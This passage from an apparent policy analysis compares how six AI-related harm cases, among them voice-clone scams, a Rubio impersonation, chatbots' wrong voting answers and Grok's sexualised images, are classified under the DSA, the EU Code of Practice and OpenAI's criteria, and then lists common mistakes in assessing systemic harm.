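The table gives the results for each case. For conduct outside the EU, the DSA and Code entries show how an equivalent European case would be classified.

| Case | Four criteria | DSA | Code: harmful manipulation | OpenAI's five criteria | Main duty or remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinez call | Individual harm | Outside | Outside | Fails on severity | Police, banks, a family's secret word |
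| Montreal call centres | Collective harm | Outside, unless a very large platform spreads the scam | Probably outside, unless one AI system runs the calls | Fails on severity | Prosecution and restitution |
| False Rubio | Shared interest at risk, no systemic damage shown | Outside | Inside | Fails on net new, probably on severity | Calling back; tests by model providers |
| IntelEye accounts | Plausible systemic risk, effect unknown | Inside | Inside, if the aim was to distort beliefs | Fails on severity | Removing accounts; data for researchers |
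| Wrong voting answers | Individual and collective; societal if a result changes | Inside, for very large services | Outside | Fails on severity | Corrections and official sources |
| Grok's images | Systemic as well as individual | Inside | Outside, but a named example of other risks | Closest to passing; severity unclear | Removal, compensation, risk reduction by X, the ban |

Of these two cases, the Code covers only the false Rubio and the DSA covers only the wrong voting answers. The Code is aimed at people who deliberately use a model to carry out a plan, so a message to one minister can be enough to qualify, but an unplanned error never is. The DSA is aimed at services with a very large public. It covers errors that nobody intended, but not a private voicemail to a minister.

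The Code and the DSA also differ on Grok's images, but for another reason. The Code's specified risk of harmful manipulation covers influence on beliefs and behaviour, and a sexualised image can ruin someone's life without influencing anybody's opinion. The DSA's list is the better guide here because it includes the interests that were harmed. An assessor who looked only at harmful manipulation would wrongly conclude that the gravest of the six cases raises no systemic issue.

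OpenAI's column is the most uniform because its severity threshold is so high. Five of the cases fail or probably fail on severity, including two that European law would treat as systemic risks. The criteria can still be right for their purpose, which is to choose the capabilities OpenAI tracks most closely, but knowing that a harm fails them tells us almost nothing about whether it is societal.

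The Montreal network shows that a disagreement can also come from the channel. If the same lie were told in an advert on a large platform instead of over the telephone, it would become part of a systemic risk assessment, although each grandparent would lose the same money. An assessor should note this as a change in who has duties, while the harm is still collective.

### Common mistakes

The Montreal call centres had far more victims than the Rubio impersonation, and they did more harm, since the Rubio messages apparently did very little. But if both had succeeded completely, the impersonation could easily have done more harm, because one minister's mistake can bind a whole country. Assessing systemic harm therefore requires knowing not only the number of victims but what share of the system they make up and who else depends on their decisions. Victim counts can also be misleading when reports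 present a count of images or accounts as a count of people.

Intent can also cause confusion, because an assessor can't use it to judge how far a harm spread. The Martinez caller was as malicious as anyone in these cases, but the harm stayed within one family. Nobody at the AI companies wanted voters to miss a deadline, yet their errors could reach every state. IntelEye's claim to have been doing research, even if true, wouldn't change what Israeli readers saw. Intent does matter for blame, for criminal charges and for applying the Code's word "strategic".

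What a model can do is also different from the harm it has done. In the voting case, 5.9 percent of answers could mislead, but the number of lost votes depends on who read them and what they did next. A thousand convincing accounts may have had a few hundred attentive readers. The Rubio messages had no known effect, but another impostor with a better script could still succeed, so a record of the case should state the harm and the risk separately.

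The last mistake is to look for one correct label. Grok's images are both an individual and a systemic harm, and each label points to different people who have to act. Using only "individual" leaves out the platform that multiplied the images, while using only "systemic" can make a child's claim seem minor. A short record avoids the choice. For the Rubio impersonation, it might read: attempted deception of at least five officials; no known loss; potential harm to states rather than to the recipients; within the Code's definition if a covered model adds to the risk; outside the DSA; reclassify if an investigation finds that an official disclosed secrets or that the impostor reached others through a stolen contact list.
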